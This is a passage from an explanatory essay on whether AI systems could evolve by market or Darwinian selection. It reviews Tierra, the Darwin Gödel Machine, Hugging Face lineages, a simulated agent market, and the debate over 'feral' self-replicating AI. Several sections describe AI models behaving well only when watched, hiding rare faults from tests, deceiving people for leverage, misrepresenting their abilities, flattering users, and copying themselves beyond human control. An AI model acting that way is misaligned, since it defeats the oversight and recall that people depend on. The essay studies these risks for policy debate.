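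Boudry and Friederich consider whether market competition could undermine this, and look at two other risky technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers cared about safety above all, so airlines published their records and investigated every accident. When a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, it exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

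These examples refute the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that buyers will make AI safe. A plane crash is sudden and public and kills customers, whereas the users who tried the flattering GPT-4o enjoyed it. Buyers also did little to select for safer nuclear reactors, since electricity from a safe reactor is the same as electricity from a dangerous one. In a version of the argument for general readers, Boudry attributes the improvement in reactors mainly to public fear of radiation, and complains that the resulting rules made them slow and expensive to build. So in that case safety came from voters and regulators, and it cost more than the industry would have chosen to spend.

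Boudry and Friederich themselves mention two further differences between reactors and AI. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways, which engineers can list and guard against, but a general AI system has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it might do harm. Engineers also understand reactors much better than the inside of a large AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply to this second point that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They note that breeding experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous, but did not make potatoes selfish.

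Rivalry between countries is a harder case, because consumers don't choose weapons. Boudry answers that even a hostile government wants AI that obeys it. It may find a robot useful if the robot attacks any target it is given, but not if the robot might turn on its owner. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would want selfish AI, though obedient AI would still endanger the people it is ordered to attack.

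### What training selects

Eric Drexler, who designed markets for computer programs with Mark Miller in the 1980s, reaches a similar view by looking at training. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, he writes that evolution selects whole organisms, which must stay alive to reproduce, so survival underlies everything an animal does. AI development instead selects parameters, network structures, training procedures and data, and keeps whatever performs its task well. A system never has to keep itself running to contribute to the next one.

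An animal that dies before reproducing passes on no genes, whereas each imperfect state of a model during training helps determine the next adjustment. Developers also adopt each other's useful ideas through publications and shared code, while bats had to evolve wings separately from birds. Many AI products now combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop, so it isn't clear which entity would have a drive to survive.

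Drexler argues that the result, by default, is a system that responds when someone gives it a task and has no aims of its own. He allows that language models can imitate the people whose writing they learn from, who want to live and to have power, and that developers can train a system to pursue goals over a long period. But he thinks such behavior results from particular choices, which other choices can correct, and is not the foundation of everything the system does.

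Like Boudry and Friederich, Drexler compares AI to domestic animals, but he sees domestication itself as the danger. Developers select systems for pleasing people, and a system can become very good at giving people what they appear to want while harming their judgment and abilities. He compares this to social media feeds, which hold people's attention as intended but also leave them more divided. The April update fits his account better than Hendrycks's, because the harm came from rewarding approval and there was no sign of a model seeking power.

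He also argues that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs would not be. Showing this would prove that safe designs are possible, but buyers and developers determine which designs spread. If customers prefer agents that act for days without asking permission, a more cautious design won't stop them from buying such agents.

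### Hidden faults, haste and AI-built successors

Like Darwin's breeders, the staff and customers who choose AI models can act only on what they see. They can't select against a fault that nobody has observed, so a model with a hidden fault sells as well as one without. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. It has about a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 conversations without doing so. If it then has 100 million conversations a day, it will do something harmful about 10,000 times a day.

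A model might also behave well because it can tell that people are selecting it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to evade selection in this way. But they call the argument circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have anything to hide. For the process to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

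Drexler's point about imitation weakens the charge of circularity. If a model can learn selfish behavior from human writing, that behavior need not come from an earlier round of selection, and tests that reward models for appearing to behave well might then preserve it. The result could be disastrous without being Darwinian, and Boudry and Friederich admit it would be little comfort that natural selection hadn't caused it.

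Rivalry can also reward haste. Boudry concedes that developers in a race may be tempted to release dangerous and untested products. The OECD's finding that models stay at the frontier only briefly suggests how strong that temptation is. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month for the four months it is among the best. If its developer alone spends another month on testing, it loses one of those months and $1 billion. If every developer has to do the same, each still gets its four months. Like Butler's mill owners, they could all benefit from a rule that none would follow alone. OpenAI's account of the April update doesn't mention rivals, so that release is better evidence of trusting the wrong measure than of haste.

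The last difficulty is that AI now helps build its successors. *The Resource Frame* notes that AI systems increasingly help design networks, tune training, generate data and evaluate other systems. Drexler sees this as an accelerating development process, not as a single entity modifying itself. Boudry and Friederich add that an AI in charge of its own improvement would plan its changes, so selection would be even less blind than it is under human breeders.

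Planning protects humans only if the planner shares their goals. When a model writes training examples or grades a candidate model, it does part of the selection that staff would otherwise do. Its habits can then pass to the next model without anyone choosing them. If a habit appears in 1% of answers and becomes 30% more common with each new model, it will appear in about 14% after ten models. Staff could correct this at any stage, but they would first have to measure it. In April 2025, OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy before each release.

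### The four questions

| | A leading model in late 2026 | GPT-4o after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on copying? | The company that owns it, within limits set by governments | OpenAI |
| Whose wants define success? | Those of customers and investors, as the company's staff interpret them | Those of a minority of paying users, until OpenAI judged them too few |
| Who supplies the resources? | Customers, investors and the owners of data centers | OpenAI, from its customers' and investors' money |
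| Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? | Only while investors kept paying | No, and it left ChatGPT while some people still wanted to pay for it |

The leading models are therefore under market selection, though companies also design them heavily at every level. The companies are also customers for their own models, which they use to write software and do research. That use does not yet pay for itself, because only outside customers or investors provide the money for chips and electricity. A company can control the copying of a model only while the parameters stay on computers it controls, and it gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model for anyone to download.

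## Open copies, evolving programs and AI agents that copy themselves

Anyone with a suitable computer can train an open-weight model further and publish the result, which others can then modify, so these models now have family trees, as living things do. Some researchers have also deliberately evolved programs, and in 2026 a biologist, a virus researcher and an AI pioneer warned that such methods could put AI beyond human control.

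### Two million models and their parents

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the site's records of 1.86 million models and linked each derived model to the one it came from. Most derived models are fine-tuned, which means trained further on new examples, or quantized, which means stored with less precise parameters so that they run on smaller computers. Developers can also add a small set of extra parameters to a model or merge several models into one.

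The trees are very uneven. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen.

To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated the labels attached to each model, such as its license, languages and task, as its DNA. They compared the labels of fine-tuned models with various degrees of kinship, giving more weight to rare terms. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more alike than a parent and its child, which random mutation would not produce.

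Suppose a model has ten traits and each of its two children changes two of them, so each child shares eight traits with its parent. If the changes are random, the siblings will usually share only six or seven traits with each other. If both children make the same two changes, they share all ten. The models on Hugging Face look more like the second case, so the changes must have a direction.

Laufer and colleagues traced several such directions. A child had a different license from its parent in about 15% of cases, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from restrictive commercial licenses to permissive ones. Some of these changes may break the terms of the parent's license. Multilingual models gave rise to English-only models. A child's description was about half as long as its parent's, and software had written at least part of the description for about 30% of derived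 models.

This is good evidence of heredity and variation, but only in the labels. Two sibling models may look alike because the same software filled in identical labels for both, even if their parameters differ a great deal. The evidence of selection is weaker still. Counting changes between parents and children shows what developers altered, but not whether the altered models went on to have more descendants. Laufer and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for one of the trends, a large market for English products, but only as a hypothesis.

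Models with long lineages also account for little of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of Hugging Face downloads to models that went through two or more rounds of derivation. No model on the site makes its own descendants; a person or a company decides to derive each one.

### Tierra: programs that nobody chose

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a simulated computer full of programs whose only function is to copy themselves. He introduced it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). The programs compete for memory to hold themselves and their offspring, and for processor time to run.

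As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and worked in four steps:

1. It found its own beginning and end and calculated its length.
2. It reserved a block of memory of that length.
3. It copied itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It released the copy, which received its own share of processor time, and then started on another.

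The memory had room for about 60,000 instructions, and about 375 programs soon filled it to the 80% limit. A routine called the reaper then removed programs to make space, generally starting with the oldest, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Tierra also introduced random copying mistakes, so that roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies contained an error. Unlike von Neumann's automaton, which kept its description on a separate tape, a Tierran program is its own description, so any change to it can pass directly to its offspring.

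One such mistake changed the marker at the start of the copying routine to match the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. Tierra let programs run, but not overwrite, instructions in one another's memory, so the short program, which Ray called a parasite, still reproduced by using a neighbor's copying routine.

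Programs of 79 instructions that resisted this parasite then appeared, followed by a parasite of 51 instructions that got past their resistance. Other programs took parasites' processor time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants came to depend on similar neighbors to reproduce, and a program of only 27 instructions exploited that cooperation by placing itself between them. All this took about a billion instructions of computing.

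Ray had not specified any of these results. In most simulations of evolution, he wrote, the programmer sets a scoring rule in advance and the software copies whatever scores well. In Tierra the programs copied themselves, so their fitness was the number of copies they left. Ray still shaped the results through the environment. For instance, he could make selection favor small programs or large ones by changing how Tierra divided processor time among them.

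Ray also made sure that the programs could not spread. He used a language that only Tierra could run, because he worried that evolving programs on real computers might become viruses that nobody could eradicate. He designed it to survive mutations as well, because almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. Tierra shows that simple, unintelligent programs can evolve to exploit one another when nobody selects them, but it shows this only for a world that Ray built to make evolution easy.

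### The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that people test

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies Darwin's name to something very different, a program that rewrites itself. The rest of the name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

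The evolving things are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and a program around it that gives the model tools and tells it how to go about a task. The model stays the same throughout, and only the program around it changes. The process begins with one simple agent in an archive and repeats a cycle:

1. Software chooses a parent from the archive. A high test score improves an agent's chances, and having many children already reduces them.
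2. The parent examines the records of its own tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new version of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks from a public benchmark and, if it can still edit code, 50 more.
4. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it did worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started trying several solutions and picking one. When the researchers put a newer model inside both agents, the original solved 19% of a larger SWE-bench sample and the evolved one solved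 59.5%, so the improvements didn't depend on one model.

The archive mattered because the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse, as did one in which the original agent wrote all the changes.

In Tierra, a program could take over the memory by making many copies of itself, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine, having many children counts against an agent when parents are picked. An agent that multiplied but could not program would not succeed. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not change. This is methodical selection, like that of Darwin's sheep specialists, except that the agents propose their own improvements.

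Zhang and colleagues warned that a benchmark can omit things people care about, such as safety, and that repeated self-modification might then worsen a fault with each generation. They ran the agents in an isolated environment with time limits and found no sign of harmful behavior.

Later systems have changed parts of the design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the performance of whole branches of the family tree to guide its search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that another system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. That gives the agents more control over variation. They would control selection only if they could also rewrite the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

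### From breeders to ecosystems

In April 2026 the journal PNAS published *Evolvable AI* by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels; and Eörs Szathmáry, an evolutionary biologist known for his work on major transitions. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as happened in Tierra.

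The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of breeding, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI could move from one kind of scenario to the other. Their first reason is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, whereas farmers have selected cattle for milk and dogs for their coats, traits that don't help an animal escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their prediction that this selection will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

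The second reason is that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary copies of a rogue program and 10 resistant ones, and each cleanup deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the resistant ones. About 100 ordinary and 9 resistant copies remain after the first cleanup, and about 1 ordinary and 8 resistant copies remain after the second. If the survivors multiply, nearly all the new copies will be resistant. If they can't multiply, more cleanups will eventually delete them all, so the argument applies only to programs that already reproduce by themselves.

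Such programs would not have to be very intelligent to do damage. The release gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behavior of mammals without having a brain. It also argues that AI and humanity use the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually take something people need. George Eliot's narrator left out this step. The argument still depends on the replicator growing large enough to matter, and most living things that share the planet with people never do.

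AI might also evolve faster than animals because it can pass on what it has learned and doesn't have to wait for helpful mutations to arise by chance. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the authors' comparison of AI with bacteria, which pick up useful genes from unrelated species. Similarly, a language model might identify an ability it lacks, find code for it and add that code to itself.

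### The exchange with Boudry

Maarten Boudry answered in a commentary for PNAS and, at greater length, in an essay. He and Friederich had already accepted, in their reply to Hendrycks, that superintelligent AIs "going feral" could be a grave danger. Boudry disputes the claim that AI is getting close to that point.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry denies that cognitive ability brings a wish to escape. He points out that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for better play, and the programs have become no harder to control. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ability alone makes a machine rebellious. But a chess program only chooses moves and can't write software or rent a computer. People now want AI agents to do both, so the chess example is little evidence that AI agents will be easy to control.

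*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2, 2026) argues that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds with a point he and Friederich had made earlier, that breeders succeeded without knowing any genetics. They did, but a hidden fault in a puppy affects only that puppy and perhaps its litter, while a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy from the first day.

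Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They say that deceiving people gives an AI system leverage over them, which might help the system gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry attributes deception to imitation of human writing and says it doesn't serve the model's interests, because the model's future copies don't depend on it. By that reasoning, deception would serve a model's interests once it helped the model's copies spread.

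The remaining dispute is about how cautious regulators should be. Müller and colleagues want them to prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry objects that such a rule ignores what people lose by doing without a technology. He blames excessive fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

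The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests, because Boudry supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. But the institute's release goes further and says humans must keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI. Taken literally, that would rule out open-weight models, which anyone can copy, whereas a ban on self-replicating agents would still allow them.

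### Can a crowd be a breeder?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that when open models are easy to copy and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones spread, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." Boudry replied that domestication has usually worked this way. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from thousands of people keeping the plants and animals that suited them, with no central program and often without a plan.

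If domestication means human control over reproduction, Boudry is right, because every model on Hugging Face results from a human decision. The people making these decisions don't coordinate with one another, but neither did the pointer owners whose choices Darwin counted as selection by man. Boudry adds that people with varied tastes should produce varied machines, as they did with dogs, which makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish.

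But even if each person controls his own copy of a model, no one controls the whole lineage. Suppose 1,000 people have copies of a model that turns out to be dangerous, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it after a warning. On average about ten copies will survive, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. The owners' independence protects variety, but it also makes a recall almost impossible. A single company withdrawing a model from its own computers doesn't have this problem.

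A crowd can also include people who want harmful traits. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mention platforms that select for engagement and adversaries who select for attack. Boudry says that such people are still breeders, like the tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that blaming evolution hides who is responsible. He is surely right about blame, but predicting what happens next also requires knowing which traits they breed for. Somebody who keeps whichever spam agents best avoid deletion is selecting for an ability that would help them survive if he lost control of them. They would be better prepared for that than a customer service agent would be.

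The human role in selection can also shrink gradually. A person may choose every new version at first, then let software keep whichever version gets the most clicks, and eventually stop looking. He remains a breeder as long as he can see what the software keeps and overrule it. If the software also started and paid for each new copy, and he had no way to stop it, his original choice of clicks would explain how the process began but would no longer give him control over it.

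### Turning the warning into a test

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who work at Indian medical research institutions, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators can't use it yet. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to ask of each AI system whether it could become a lineage. An assessor would look at five properties:

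- whether it can start new instances of itself;
- whether changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to successors;
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging;
- whether anything selects among the variants, from benchmarks and market performance to evasion;
- whether it can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser, a cloud computing account or a robot.

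The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection. But software outside the agents starts each new round, and the agents run in an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach. Counting such properties would be misleading, because a system could have three or four of them and still be entirely under human control. A system's ability to start and sustain copies by itself deserves far more weight than the other properties.

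Rana and Singh also want firm limits, such as bans on agents acquiring cloud computers by themselves or deploying themselves unsupervised. Developers would have to be able to revoke any variant and would keep records of what each one descends from. A large company could do this, but it would be harder on Hugging Face, where model descriptions shrink by about half from parent to child and the models furthest from the original developer are likely to have the poorest records.

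Their limits are mostly prohibitions, though they ask for thresholds that can be measured. One could be based on fitness, the average number of further copies that each copy of an agent leaves without human help. If that number is 0.9, 1,000 agents will dwindle to about 5 after 50 rounds of copying, while at 1.1 they will grow to about 117,000. Epidemiologists use the same test to judge whether a disease will spread, checking whether each case causes more than one other on average. An agent's fitness would depend on its surroundings, as it did for Spiegelman's RNA molecules, so a low figure in a well-guarded laboratory would not guarantee a low figure elsewhere.

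### What a lasting lineage would need

Müller and colleagues note in their reply that tests have shown AI models copying themselves. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but makes the move to an ecosystem possible. A model that copies itself once has done what one of Moore's plants would do in its first season, but three other things have to follow before selection can change a lineage.

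Darwinian selection requires heritable variation, which exact copies of a model's parameters don't provide. The text and code around the model are a likelier source. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. If a copy kept those revisions, it would inherit what its parent had learned.

Resources are harder to obtain. Tierra gave every new program a free share of processor time. Outside Tierra, computers have owners who pay for the electricity and may notice that something else is using it. Boudry compares feral AI to computer viruses, which defenders have fought for decades without a permanent victory for either side. He expects people to use obedient AI to hunt feral AI. An agent could avoid being hunted by renting its computers legitimately, but then it would need an income, and its survival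 would again depend on customers.

Selection also needs repeated generations. At the speed of Ray's first program, a billion instructions allow about 1.2 million births, or some 3,300 for each place in the memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in two weeks, and at that rate it would take almost 600 years to produce 1.2 million. It may not need that many, because its agents propose sensible changes while Tierra's mutations were blind. Boudry expects selfish drives to arise only after thousands or millions of generations of blind selection. He may be right about drives, but other unwanted traits can appear much sooner.

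### Agents that have to earn their keep

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of simulated money and earned 100 for any answer.

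In one market, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for each token of output. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and the software replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a rewritten version of one of the five most profitable survivors' prompts. A third setup had no money, and the software removed two agents at random each round. The researchers ran each setup ten times.

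| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, agents evolved to give short answers that were nearly always wrong. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also made them less accurate. One of the evolved prompts began "You are a silent calculator." In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

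Rewriting alone doesn't explain this. Without selection, prompts drifted, if anything, toward longer and more accurate answers, though that change could have been chance. The agents didn't plan it either. They had no information about the payments and no memory of earlier rounds, and the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payments. The payments did the selecting, as the fuel supply did among Alchian's travelers.

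This was market selection, since an agent lasted as long as its income covered its costs. But the imaginary customer paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. A real customer who checked the sums would have left. Pilgrim and colleagues think the danger is in work that nobody checks, and there are many such jobs. Their result is also relevant to Boudry's crowd of breeders, because a crowd that pays for one trait may get another that none of its members wanted.

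The simulation is less informative about agents operating independently in the real world, because its money was imaginary, the experimenters paid the real bills, and their software removed and copied the agents. The agents also never traded with one another. In a study by Ying and others that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, agents did compete for contracts, and they came to misrepresent their abilities in order to win. But those agents rewrote their own instructions, so the deception came from individual learning rather than from copies of successful agents replacing failed ones.

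Anyone who claims that a real agent covers its own costs should be able to produce its accounts. An agent with a wallet and some customers may still depend on its owner. If it earns $300 a month and spends $200 on computing, it still runs at a loss if its owner also spends $500 worth of time each month repairing it. The accounts would need to show that outsiders' payments cover everything, including repairs, and that the agent stops running when they don't. To show a lineage, the accounts would also need to show that the agent's profits pay for successors that inherit whatever made it successful.

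### The four questions

| | Who decides on copying? | Whose wants define success? | Who supplies the resources? | Would the lineage continue if humans stopped buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Anyone who downloads them | Those of the people who modify and use them | Those people, and sites that store the files | Stored copies would last, but only people make new ones |
| Tierra's programs | The programs | Nobody's | Ray's computer | Yes, while somebody left the computer on |
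| Darwin Gödel Machine | Software that follows the researchers' rule | Those of the researchers who chose the benchmarks | The researchers | No, once the researchers stopped paying |
| Agents in the simulated market | The experimenters' software | Those of an imaginary customer, as the payment rule expresses them | The experimenters | No |
| Feral agents, if any became established | The agents | Nobody's | The owners of computers that the agents rent or take over | Yes, while they could get computers |

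Only Tierra's programs have been under replicator-style selection, and Ray could have ended it by switching off one machine. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model that way, though these models cannot reproduce without people. A feral agent built on one would not need a person to decide to copy it, and its makers could not recall the parameters it ran on.
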